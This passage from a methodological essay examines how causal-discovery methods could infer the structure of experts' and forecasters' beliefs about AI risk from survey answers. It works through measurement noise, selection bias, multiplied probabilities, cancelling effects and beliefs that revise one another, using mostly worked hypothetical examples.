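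The independences that FCI infers may well be wrong in a small sample. Suppose one disposition correlates at 0.8 with D and P but at only 0.4 with T and A. T and A then correlate at 0.16, and each has a partial correlation of 0.16 with P given D. With 179 respondents, the Fisher z test would miss each of these three correlations in more than 40% of samples. When it misses all three, FCI draws D → P even though no answer influences any other. Before trusting the arrow, an analyst should use equivalence tests to check that these correlations are at least close to zero.

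Field's results suggest that the pattern probably doesn't hold among AI experts. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about is an imperfect measure of T, but it correlated highly with other beliefs, so T and A are unlikely to be independent. Preferred pace varies strongly with views on control. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, and those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8. If T and A aren't independent, those averages are compatible with D → P, with P → D, and with a disposition that shapes all of these views.

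Even if the pattern held, D → P would describe an effect of the probability of catastrophe. To establish T → D by the same reasoning, the survey would need to record something that influences T.

### Background variables as outside causes

Place of study may be an outside cause of T. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, it was associated with an 11-year difference in timelines. Place of study came before the beliefs, so any edge between it and T has an arrowhead at T. If place of study correlated with D but was independent of D given T, FCI would draw T → D and rule out a hidden cause of both T and D.

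When a disposition does influence both T and D, that independence fails, but the background variable can still be useful as an *instrument*. An instrument is a variable that changes one belief and can affect a second belief only through the first. Suppose respondents educated in Asia are 0.4 standard deviations higher on T than the others, and 0.1 higher on D. If place of study affects D only through T, then raising T by one standard deviation raises D by

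0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

The disposition cancels out of the calculation if it is equally common in both groups. Under bottom-line inference or a pure shared disposition, something that directly changed only T would not change D, so the ratio would be zero.

The exclusion assumption is that place of study affects D only through T, which is hard to believe here. Countries differ in how their newspapers cover AI, in how much people trust technology and government, and perhaps in how people use percentages. Any of these could change D directly. If such differences account for 0.05 of the 0.1 gap in D, the true effect is 0.125, half the estimate. Place of study might even affect the shared disposition whose influence the analyst hoped to avoid.

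If a hidden disposition affects both T and D, place of study can still predict D after controlling for T even when the exclusion assumption holds, because T is a collider between place of study and the disposition. Checking whether the prediction disappears is therefore not a valid test of the assumption. Suppose place of study correlates with T at 0.2, the disposition has loadings of 0.7 on T and D, and T has no effect on D. Place of study and D are then independent, as the assumption requires, but their partial correlation given T is −0.11. A better check is to compare the groups on questions that timelines shouldn't affect, such as the risk of nuclear war. If their answers differ, place of study probably affects beliefs through something besides T.

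Sample size is also a problem. If place of study correlates with T at 0.2 and T raises D with a coefficient of 0.25, place of study and D correlate at only 0.05. Detecting a correlation that small 80% of the time takes about 3,100 people, but 2,704 answered the 2023 question about extremely bad outcomes.

The format of the timelines question is a better outside cause in one respect, because AI Impacts assigned it at random and so respondents' dispositions could not influence it. Respondents who named years put human-level AI half as far away as those who gave probabilities for fixed dates. If people derive D from the timelines they have just given, those who named years should give a higher probability of catastrophe.

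If the format moves recorded timelines by 0.7 standard deviations and T again raises D with a coefficient of 0.25, about 1,150 respondents would be enough to detect the difference in D, fewer than half the number who answered. The comparison requires that the timelines question came before the one about catastrophe, and that giving probabilities for dates doesn't change how people answer later questions in percentages. A clear difference in the predicted direction would be evidence for forward inference, because a shared disposition could not explain it. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, since the format may have changed the dates people wrote down without changing when they expect AGI.

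## Noisy answers and selected respondents

An analyst can control only for the percentage that a respondent writes down for takeoff (K), which is a noisy record of what she believes. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) represents this noise with an arrow from each true variable to its recorded version, and notes that independences among the true variables typically do not hold among the recorded ones. Independences can also fail because of who chose to answer. The figures in the examples below are again made up, except where the text names a survey.

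### A noisy control leaves a false link

In the chain T → K → D, timelines (T) affect the probability of catastrophe (D) only through takeoff. Suppose each arrow has a correlation of 0.7 and each answer has a reliability of 0.7, so 30% of its variance is random error. The noise multiplies every correlation by 0.7. T and K now correlate at 0.49, as do K and D, and T and D correlate at 0.34. The partial correlation of T and D given K should be zero, but it is

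(0.343 − 0.49²) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.14.

Unlike most effects of random error, this mistake becomes more likely in a larger sample, because 0.14 is the real partial correlation between the recorded answers.

| Respondents | Samples in which a 5% test reports a direct link between T and D |
| --- | --- |
| 59 | 17% |
| 179 | 44% |
| 430 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The noise in K causes the false link. If only K were noisy, the partial correlation would be 0.22. If K were exact, the partial correlation would be zero, however noisy the answers on T and D were. An analyst with a limited number of questions should therefore use most of them to measure the belief she plans to control for.

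Noise can also make the wrong belief look like the middle of the chain. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of exercise, which burns calories, which causes weight loss. If the calorie count is noisy enough, exercise can appear unrelated to calories after controlling for weight loss, and a researcher may conclude that losing weight burns calories. In the paper's numerical example with 100 observations, this reversal occurred once noise made up more than about 30% of the middle variable's variance. At about 25%, the tests gave a combination of results that no causal graph could produce under the usual assumptions.

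The same reversal could make forward inference look like its opposite. Suppose T correlates with K at 0.5 and K with D at 0.9, and only the answer on K is noisy, with a reliability of 0.5. The partial correlation between T and D given the recorded K is then 0.31, while that between T and the recorded K given D is only 0.10. With 179 respondents, the test would detect the T–D correlation in 99% of samples but miss the T–K correlation in 75%. PC would usually output T–D–K, with D in the middle, as if respondents had started from a probability of catastrophe.

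LiNGAM infers causal direction from the shape of the errors, which it assumes are independent. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) explains that measurement noise breaks this assumption too.

### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is to ask several questions about each belief and average the answers. If the questions have independent errors, the average of k questions with reliability 0.7 has a reliability of 0.7k / (1 + 0.7(k − 1)). In the chain with correlations of 0.7, this gives:

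| Questions per belief | Reliability of the average | T and D given K | Respondents at which 80% of samples show the false link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 430 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 690 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 1,070 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 2,110 |

Averaging shrinks the false link but doesn't remove it. It also lengthens the questionnaire, and if each person gets fewer topics to compensate, fewer people answer questions on any given combination of topics. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that affect all of a person's answers, such as a habit of writing low percentages.

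The second correction uses an estimate of reliability. Dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the correlation between the true beliefs. In the chain, 0.49 becomes 0.7, 0.343 becomes 0.49, and the partial correlation returns to zero. But the result is sensitive to the estimate:

- If the analyst assumes a reliability of 0.8 when it is really 0.7, a false link of 0.09 remains.
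- If she assumes 0.6, she gets a partial correlation of −0.29, twice as large as the one she set out to remove.

Underestimating reliability is thus the more dangerous mistake, and some standard methods underestimate it by design. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* points out that classical test theory supplies lower bounds on reliability, several of them close to the true value under reasonable conditions. Reporting a lower bound is cautious when describing a questionnaire, but using one in this formula overcorrects.

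Even with the correct reliability, the correction increases sampling error. In this example, the standard error is about 2.3 times that of a partial correlation from exact answers, so the same precision requires more than five times as many respondents. With 179 people, the 95% confidence interval around a corrected estimate of zero would run from about −0.34 to 0.34.

Blom and colleagues offer a method for when nobody has measured the reliability. If four answers pass the tetrad test, the analyst can subtract variance from one of them until the other three become independent given it. The amount subtracted is an upper limit on that answer's noise. For four answers with a shared disposition and loadings of 0.7, the limit is 51% of the variance. The analyst then considers every noise level up to the limit and reports "dependent", "independent" or "unknown". In this case, the partial correlation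 between T and alignment difficulty (A) given D ranges from 0.33 to 0, so the correct result is "unknown".

Latent variable models estimate the noise and the links among beliefs together. *Quantifying and addressing the impact of measurement error in network models* (de Ron, Robinaugh and colleagues, 2022) compared them with simpler methods on simulated chains of variables, with three questions per variable and samples of 250 to 5,000. When only one question per variable was used, noise mainly hid true links in small samples, and false links became more common as samples grew. Averages, factor scores (which weight each question by how well it measures the belief) and a network estimated directly among latent variables all combined the questions, and all did much better overall. In large, very noisy samples, though, averages and factor scores produced slightly more false links than single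 questions did, because they still contained some noise and had more power to detect its effects.

The latent network avoids that problem if its model is right, but it takes much more computation and assumes that the questions' errors are independent. Averaging also makes assumptions, and *Thinking twice about sum scores* (McNeish and Wolf, 2020) describes adding up answers as a constrained version of factor analysis. If a survey asks only one question about takeoff, neither approach can separate belief from error without outside information.

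### What framing experiments reveal about noise

Nobody has published the reliability of AI researchers' answers, but the AI Impacts surveys contain indirect evidence. For example, two question formats about timelines for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) produced estimates of 17 and 34 years.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. As Grace and colleagues point out, an occupation is roughly a complex task or a set of tasks, so being able to do every task seems to include being able to do every occupation, or nearly so. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't specific to one sample.

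The researchers don't know why answers to the tasks and occupations questions differed. The occupations question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through these examples may have made respondents more cautious. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked about feasibility.

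These gaps don't measure random error directly. If a format added the same number of years to everyone's answer, the correlations within that format would stay the same. But if wording can move the group's forecast by 69 years, many respondents probably work out a date while reading the question, and the wording is unlikely to affect them all in the same way.

Some answers also appear to be plain mistakes. In the 2023 survey, 196 people, or 7%, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance that HLMI would exist by 2043 than by 2033. AI Impacts removed those answers, but any misreading that produced rising probabilities is still in the data. Wording doesn't always affect answers, however. Adding an example about biased AI to a question on the priority of safety research made no detectable difference among 1,329 respondents.

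### Pooling the two timeline formats

The harm from pooling depends on the analysis. Suppose again that the formats make average answers on T differ by 0.7 standard deviations. Each half's average is then 0.35 from the overall average, which raises the variance of T from 1 to 1.12.

Pooling only slightly reduces the correlation between T and D, from 0.25 to 0.24. It matters more when T is the control. If K and D each correlate with T at 0.7 and have no other connection, pooling raises their partial correlation given T from zero to 0.09.

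Pooling also creates a correlation between any two timeline answers, because each participant saw only one format throughout the survey. With a shift of 0.7 on both questions, two otherwise unrelated answers would correlate at 0.11. Averaging a respondent's dates for HLMI and for narrower milestones wouldn't cancel the shift, and the extra correlation would make the dates look more reliable than they are.

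The remedy is to rank the answers separately within each format and then combine the halves. This keeps all of the roughly 179 people who answered on T, K and D in one analysis, instead of splitting them into two groups of about 90. It is also safer than adjusting for workplace, because formats were assigned at random and so respondents' prior beliefs couldn't affect which one they got. Ranking also handles answers of "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100,000,000 years.

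If one format is noisier than the other, the two halves will have different correlations even after ranking. The analyst should compare these correlations, although with 90 people in each half, only a difference of about 0.3 or more would be statistically significant.

### How selection creates dependence

Suppose T and A are independent in the population, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and people answer the survey only if T + A is above zero. Any respondent with long timelines must then think alignment is hard. Taking part is a collider between T and A, and every analysis of the respondents conditions on it.

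The size of the effect follows from two variances. In the population, T + A and T − A both have a variance of 2. Keeping only positive sums reduces the first to 2(1 − 2/π) = 0.73 and leaves the second unchanged. The covariance of T and A is a quarter of the difference between these variances, and the variance of each belief is a quarter of their total:

(0.73 − 2) / (0.73 + 2) = −0.47.

PC would draw an edge between T and A, although neither influences the other and they have no common cause. The version of FCI described earlier wouldn't help, since it assumes that answers don't affect participation.

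Real participation also depends on free time, payment and whether the email went to spam. The table shows how the false correlation depends on the link between each belief and overall willingness to respond, assuming that people respond when that willingness passes a threshold.

| Correlation of T and of A with willingness | 50% respond | 15% respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
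| 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.71 (nothing else matters) | −0.47 | −0.67 |

Nonresponse therefore distorts correlations mainly when beliefs are strongly related to participation, whether the response rate is low or high.

Selection on D alone is easier to handle. In the shared-disposition model with loadings of 0.7, keeping only people with above-average D lowers the correlation between T and A from 0.49 to 0.40. Their partial correlation given D stays at 0.33, because controlling for D accounts for the selection. The comparison of T and A given D, which best separates the three explanations, therefore remains valid when selection depends only on D, but not when it also depends on T and A.

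### A general factor can vanish among the most worried

Heninger proposed looking for a general factor of doom among AI safety researchers. They may be one of the worst groups to study for this if people enter the field because they are worried overall. In the next table, the answers again share a disposition with loadings of 0.7, and people are selected on the sum of all four answers.

| Who is in the sample | Each pair of answers | Each pair, given the other two |
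| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| The more worried half | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The most worried 15% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| The most worried 5% | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Among the most worried 15%, the answers look unrelated, although one disposition causes all of them. An analyst might conclude that these people had considered each question separately.

Clinical psychologists have the same difficulty when they study links among symptoms in patients who were diagnosed by how many of those symptoms they had. de Ron, Fried and Epskamp (2019), in *Psychological networks in clinical populations*, simulated such samples from a network based on 2,807 patients with major depression. Standard methods recovered the true network less accurately as the symptom score required for inclusion rose, and selection produced negative links between symptoms.

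Collecting more data doesn't remove selection bias. In *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score*, Boot, de Ron and colleagues (2025) simulated nine symptoms with 29 true links, all positive, and kept only people with at least five symptoms. As the sample grew from 500 to 5,000, the ordinary estimates stayed far from the truth and the share of spurious negative links rose.

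Their correction relies on the cut-off making some answers certain. If a patient in the sample has exactly four symptoms apart from insomnia, she must have insomnia, so her case gives no information about what predicts it. The correction drops such cases when predicting insomnia and does the same for every other symptom, which removes the bias. It needs a known cut-off and yes-or-no answers. Boot and colleagues say it isn't clear how to extend the method to Gaussian networks, which analysts use for percentages and five-point scales.

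The need to correct for selection depends on the question. *The Sum of All Fears* (Haslbeck, Ryan and Dablander, 2022) shows that a network estimated from selected respondents describes those respondents without bias. Bias arises when researchers use the network to describe the general population or, as here, to infer direct causes.

### Selection at the Summit

When the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security published their survey, several commenters objected to the sample. One argued that people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and avoid such events. Another said the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers had cautioned that the sample probably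 leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously. The 59 published responses also come only from attendees who agreed to share them.

The answers on timelines are unusually close together. Every attendee put the 50% date for AGI between 2027 and 2045, and half put it between 2031 and 2036. A narrow range weakens correlations, so the Summit's 0.25 between T and D may understate the relation in the wider field:

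- If attendance depended on T alone, and timelines vary twice as much in the wider field, the correlation there would be about 0.46.
- If attendees were the more worried half of the field, judged by T and D together, it would be about 0.64.

Either figure would be closer to the heavy correlation that Kokotajlo expected, but neither would show that respondents derive one belief from the other. A wider sample would include communities that differ on both T and D, and those differences alone can produce a correlation, as with the safety researchers and academics in Field's survey.

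Answers are also less reliable in a narrow sample, because true beliefs vary less while the random error stays the same. If selection halves the variance of the true belief, a question's reliability falls from 0.7 in the wider field to 0.54 in the sample. An analyst should therefore not apply a reliability estimate from AI Impacts' respondents to those at the Summit.

### When weighting or a broader sample helps

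AI Impacts surveyed a much wider group, but only 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues consider this typical for a survey with so many invitations. They described the topic as "the future of AI progress", offered $50 and sent at least four reminders. These steps should weaken the link between people's beliefs and whether they took part. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

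They also compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these traits had little relation to respondents' views on HLMI. This makes it less likely that the differences in response rates biased the average views, but it doesn't show how T and A are related among the 85% who didn't respond. Respondents who had thought more about HLMI gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment (9% versus 5%). If interest in the subject also made people more likely to respond, some selection on D remains.

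Weighting can correct for the traits that AI Impacts measured. The analyst weights each respondent in inverse proportion to the response rate of people with the same traits, so respondents from industry count for more. If 30% of invitees worked in industry, this would reduce the effective sample size only from 179 to about 164. Weighting works if participation is unrelated to beliefs among people with the same recorded traits. It can't correct a sample that excludes everyone with T + A below zero, because the sample contains no one from that group to weight.

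A broader sample reduces selection bias if people's beliefs have less effect on whether they join it. For example, inviting everyone who published at a conference is better than surveying the attendees of a meeting on existential risk. Inviting more people who would join for the same reasons makes the estimated correlation more precise but does not reduce the bias.

Offering payment to a random subset of invitees is one way to check whether selection affects the results. AI Impacts first tested its $50 reward by offering it to a random 5% of its list and not to another 5%, and the group offered it responded at a substantially higher rate. A future survey could do this on a larger scale and compare the correlation between T and A in the two groups. A clear difference would be evidence of selection, since the groups held the same beliefs on average before anyone decided whether to respond.

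## Beliefs that imply, offset or adjust to one another

The way people reason can mislead an analyst even when their answers are exact and the sample is perfectly random. A respondent might calculate her probability of catastrophe (D) from her other answers. She might have two reasons that push the same answer in opposite directions. Or she might revise several beliefs in light of one another until they fit together. The figures in the examples are again hypothetical unless the text names a survey or a published forecast.

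### Probabilities that people calculate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplies six probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Closest belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes feasible to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | timelines (T) |
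| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | none |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | alignment difficulty (A) |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | none |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | takeoff (K), loosely |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | none |

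The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%. The fifth premise is somewhat connected to takeoff speed because, if takeoff is slow, Carlsmith is less sure that the damage would keep growing.

Logarithms turn a product into a sum. In the simplest case, D = T + A, where T is the log of the probability that AGI arrives in time and A is the log of the probability that alignment then fails. If T and A are independent and vary equally, each correlates with D at 0.71, and their partial correlation given D is

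(0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1.

Among people with the same D, anyone with a higher T must have an A that is lower by the same amount. If D is split into six such parts, any two have a partial correlation of −0.2 given D, and −1 given D and the other four.

A negative partial correlation between T and A given D was the clearest sign of forward inference, but it no longer singles out forward inference when T and A have to multiply to D. Someone could settle on a D of 5%, choose a timeline, and then pick whatever probability of alignment failure makes the product 5%. T and A would again have a partial correlation of −1 given D. The ordinary correlations are more informative here. If the first two numbers people choose are independent, T and A will be uncorrelated under forward inference, whereas T and D will be uncorrelated if people start with D and adjust A to fit.

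The arithmetic also makes the PC algorithm fail. Suppose the pace at which respondents want AI to develop (P) depends only on D. PC keeps the true edges T–D and A–D, then tests whether D and P are independent given T and A. But T and A fully determine D, so D has no variation left and the partial correlation is zero divided by zero. Some software will stop with an error. If the software instead treats a constant as independent of everything, which is formally correct, PC deletes the edge between D and P. The analyst would then report that p(doom) has no direct influence on the preferred pace, when it is the only influence in this population.

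Few people calculate so strictly. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his product to cover scenarios that don't fit his premises, and in May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six printed probabilities unchanged. Adjustments like these give D some variation of its own, but perhaps too little for a test to detect its link to P. If they account for 5% of the variance in D, and D correlates with P at 0.5, the partial correlation of D and P given T and A is only 0.13. With 179 respondents, PC would delete the true edge between D and P in about 60% of samples. An analyst who suspects that people calculated D should avoid controlling for all its parts when studying D's effects.

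Multiplication also amplifies anything the steps have in common. Carlsmith writes that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations are salient to him. Raising each of six equal steps from 46% to 68% is enough to produce that tenfold change. If a general outlook accounts for 10% of the variance in the log of each of six otherwise independent steps, it accounts for 40% of the variance in the sum of those logs, because the shared part always adds in the same direction while the independent parts partly average out. The outlook would correlate at 0.32 with each step and at 0.63 with D. An analyst might therefore conclude that people had based D directly on their outlook, even though they had all calculated it from the steps.

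An October 2022 survey asked 42 people, most of whom found it through the blog Astral Codex Ten, how likely each of Carlsmith's steps was and how long it would take. It also asked directly for the probability of catastrophe if someone invents advanced AI. The direct answers averaged 42%, while the answers for the steps implied 22%. Such a gap could come from a bias Carlsmith describes, in which people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each additional premise lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90% on any of six steps can't get more than 53% overall.

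But the gap could arise even if every respondent multiplied correctly. Suppose two people answer 78% and 6%, and each answer is exactly the product of the probabilities that person gave for the steps. Their ordinary average is 42%, but their geometric mean is 22%. The geometric mean of the survey's direct answers was much closer to 22%. The answers of 37 respondents are public, so an analyst could compare each person's direct answer with the product of the probabilities they gave for the steps, leaving out the first step because the direct question already assumes that AI exists.

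The same survey's organiser found almost no correlation between two answers that one might expect to rise together: how much harder aligned systems will at first be to build than misaligned ones, and how long the wait will be between the first solution to alignment and an easy one. This suggests that people may not connect beliefs in the expected way. However, only 22 people gave a date for solving alignment, and a sample of that size can't distinguish a correlation below about 0.4 from zero.

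### Effects that cancel

Replying to Heninger, Kokotajlo described two opposing links between timelines and takeoff: short timelines go with fast takeoff if AGI is easy to build, but a slow takeoff can also shorten timelines by speeding up research. If the two effects were equally strong, the correlation between T and K would disappear.

Let E be how easy a respondent thinks AGI is to build, and give every answer a variance of 1. E raises K by 0.5 and T by 0.6, while K lowers T by 0.3. The correlation between T and K is

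0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.

PC deletes the edge between T and K after its first test. If the survey left out E, the analyst will conclude that neither belief influences the other. If the survey included E, the result is worse. E correlates with both T and K, and the separating set for T and K is empty, so PC makes E a collider (T → E ← K). That graph omits one of the three true arrows and reverses the other two, however many people answer. Controlling for E would reveal the missing link, a partial correlation of −0.29, but PC has already deleted the edge.

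Cancelling effects could explain why Heninger saw no correlation between T and K in his spot check, but the sample may have been too small to show one, or the two beliefs may be unrelated.

A different cancellation can hide forward inference. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) analyze a graph of three linked variables that applies directly to T → K, T → D and K → D. Controlling for the collider D lowers the partial correlation of T and K, while the arrow from T to K raises it. If the unexplained part of each answer has a variance of 1, the two effects cancel whenever the strength of T → K equals the product of the other two strengths, for example when T → K is 0.25 and the other two are each 0.5.

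T and K then correlate overall but are independent given D. PC deletes the edge between T and K, puts D in their separating set and outputs the undirected path T–D–K. That output is consistent with bottom-line inference but not with forward inference.

An exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but near-cancellations cause the same problem because a tiny correlation can't be distinguished from zero in a finite sample. In the first example, E contributes +0.3 to the correlation between T and K. About 184 people probably answered questions about both beliefs in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. With a sample that size, the test would miss the correlation at least one time in five if the direct effect were anywhere between about −0.1 and −0.5.

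Uhler and colleagues measured how common near-violations of faithfulness are. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with the strength of each arrow drawn evenly from −1 to 1. They then counted how often at least one partial correlation that the graph didn't force to be zero still fell below a threshold. For graphs of ten variables with about two neighbours each, the results were:

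| Threshold | Graphs with a near-violation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

Ten variables is about the length of Heninger's list. With only T, K, A and D, fewer partial correlations can go wrong. Uhler and colleagues prove a minimum for trees, which are graphs with a single route between any two variables and with all arrows leading away from one starting point. Bottom-line inference is a tree that starts from D. For a tree with p variables and a threshold of λ, the share of near-violations is at least

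1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1).

For four beliefs, this is 27% at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.2, which is roughly the smallest partial correlation that a sample of 179 respondents can reliably detect.

In trees, near-violations come from weak arrows, not from cancelling, so they become much rarer if every arrow is strong. Where several routes connect two variables, the effects of strong arrows can cancel too. In the densest graphs that Uhler and colleagues simulated, requiring strong arrows made almost no difference to how often near-violations occurred.

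Correlations may cancel somewhat less often among beliefs about AI risk than in these random graphs, because most of the proposed links between the beliefs are positive. If all the links were positive, ordinary correlations could not cancel as in the first example, but partial correlations could still cancel after controlling for a collider, as in the second.

The problem disappears if the analyst knows the order of the variables. As Uhler and colleagues explain, she can test each possible arrow once, controlling for the other earlier variables, without assuming faithfulness. A reliable record of which belief each respondent formed first would therefore supply the directions of the arrows and remove a source of error.

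### Beliefs that revise one another

The causal graphs so far have had no loops, but people's beliefs can affect each other in a loop. Someone may raise her p(doom) after hearing that AGI is near, decide that alignment must be harder than she thought, and then raise her p(doom) again. Carlsmith may have done something similar on a small scale. He restated his argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which also multiply to about 5%. He says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across versions, so he could have adjusted either set to fit the other.

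If all the beliefs adjust to one another, they can produce the same correlations as a shared disposition. Suppose a rise of 1 in any of the four directly raises each of the others by about 0.16, each belief also has an independent source of variation, and respondents keep revising until nothing changes. Every pair of answers then correlates at 0.49, exactly as under a shared disposition with loadings of 0.7. The partial correlations and tetrads are also the same, so no statistic computed from the correlations can distinguish the two explanations. An argument that directly changed only one belief could distinguish them. If it raised T by 1 and kept it there, the other three would each settle 0.23 higher under mutual adjustment, but wouldn't move under a shared disposition.

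A loop between only two beliefs leaves more evidence. Suppose T raises D by 0.5, D and A raise each other by 0.4, and the independent part of each belief has a variance of 1. T and A then correlate at 0.18, because timelines affect views on alignment through D. Their partial correlation given D is −0.17, because D is also a collider between them. Neither value is zero, so PC keeps every edge, as it would for a shared disposition. The negative sign counts against a shared disposition, but it fits forward inference from correlated premises just as well. An analyst would therefore miss that these respondents also adjust their views on alignment to match their p(doom).

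Some discovery methods allow for loops. Thomas Richardson's cyclic causal discovery algorithm, published in 1996, makes use of combinations of independences that no graph without loops can produce. To see one, add K to the example. Hadshar reports that teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued that a fast takeoff would leave only a few attempts at alignment, which is a reason for K to influence A. The graph is then T → D ⇄ A ← K. If K raises A by 0.5 and all effects are linear:

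- T and K are independent when the analyst controls for nothing;
- they have a partial correlation of −0.08 given D alone, or given A alone;
- they are independent again given both D and A.

When PC finds the first independence, it deletes the edge between T and K and never runs the other tests. It then draws arrows from both T and K to both D and A, although T doesn't directly influence A and K doesn't directly influence D. Richardson's algorithm runs the other tests, but it needs about 1,300 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.08.

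LiNG, which extends LiNGAM to graphs with loops, uses the shape of the errors instead. For T → D ⇄ A with the strengths above, it would find two candidate graphs, the true one and one in which D and A raise each other with a strength of 2.5. In the second graph, each round of revision would be about six times as large as the last, so nobody would settle on an answer. The analyst can therefore discard it. Like LiNGAM, LiNG requires non-normal errors and no hidden confounders, and skewed percentages can mislead it in the same way.

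Both methods treat the answers as settled beliefs. If some respondents have recently changed their minds and are still working out the consequences, the survey mixes their partly adjusted beliefs with other people's settled ones.

### How one person reasons and how people differ

All these methods compare different people, but inference happens within one person. For example, everyone might raise their p(doom) if they came to expect AGI sooner, but people with long timelines might happen to be more pessimistic about institutions, which would raise their p(doom) too. T and D could then be uncorrelated across respondents, even though each respondent connects them.

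Conditional forecasts measure the connection more directly. After the tournament, its organisers asked participants for the probability of human extinction on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar gives the median answers beside tournament forecasts from the participants who took this follow-up survey:

| Median forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
| --- | --- | --- |
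| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Conditioning on AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' median forecast for 2100 and triples the experts'. The increases look smaller, about 2.6 and 2 times, when measured from the medians for all superforecasters and all experts in the tournament (0.38% and 3%), but this compares different groups of people.

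Even the like-for-like increases are uncertain because the wording changed. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question was about human extinction, without naming a cause. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a median of 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100, the same as their later answer assuming AGI. If they took the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may have made little difference to their answers. The follow-up also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so the release of ChatGPT had probably changed some participants' views before they answered.

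Taken at face value, though, the forecasts show that beliefs about timelines can matter to a person's forecast of extinction yet explain little of the disagreement between people. Both the experts and the superforecasters think AGI by 2070 would make extinction considerably more likely. Assuming AGI by 2070 removes much of their disagreement about timelines, but the experts' median forecast of extinction is still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption. On a log scale, the gap shrinks by less than a fifth.

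A conditional forecast also doesn't measure the effect of an argument about timing alone. The median superforecaster in the follow-up gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, so most of them were imagining a world they considered unlikely. In that world, AGI was easier to build than they expected, which may also change their views on takeoff and alignment.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed this kind of question further. In structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, they produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change participants' views about AI risk. They also measured how much information each question would provide about whether AI will cause human extinction.

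An analyst could test for conditional independence in a single respondent's beliefs by asking her for conditional forecasts. Suppose she gives an 80% chance of fast takeoff if timelines are short and 20% if they are long. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow, whatever the timelines. Her probability of catastrophe is then 26% given short timelines and 14% given long ones, but in her beliefs timelines and catastrophe are conditionally independent given takeoff speed. The analyst can establish this without other respondents or any assumption about faithfulness or hidden confounders.

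This would require a longer questionnaire. Even if T, K and A each had only two possible answers, she would have to give a probability of catastrophe for eight combinations. Her answers would describe how her beliefs fit together now, but not how she arrived at them, because someone who started with a p(doom) and found reasons for it later could give the same eight numbers.
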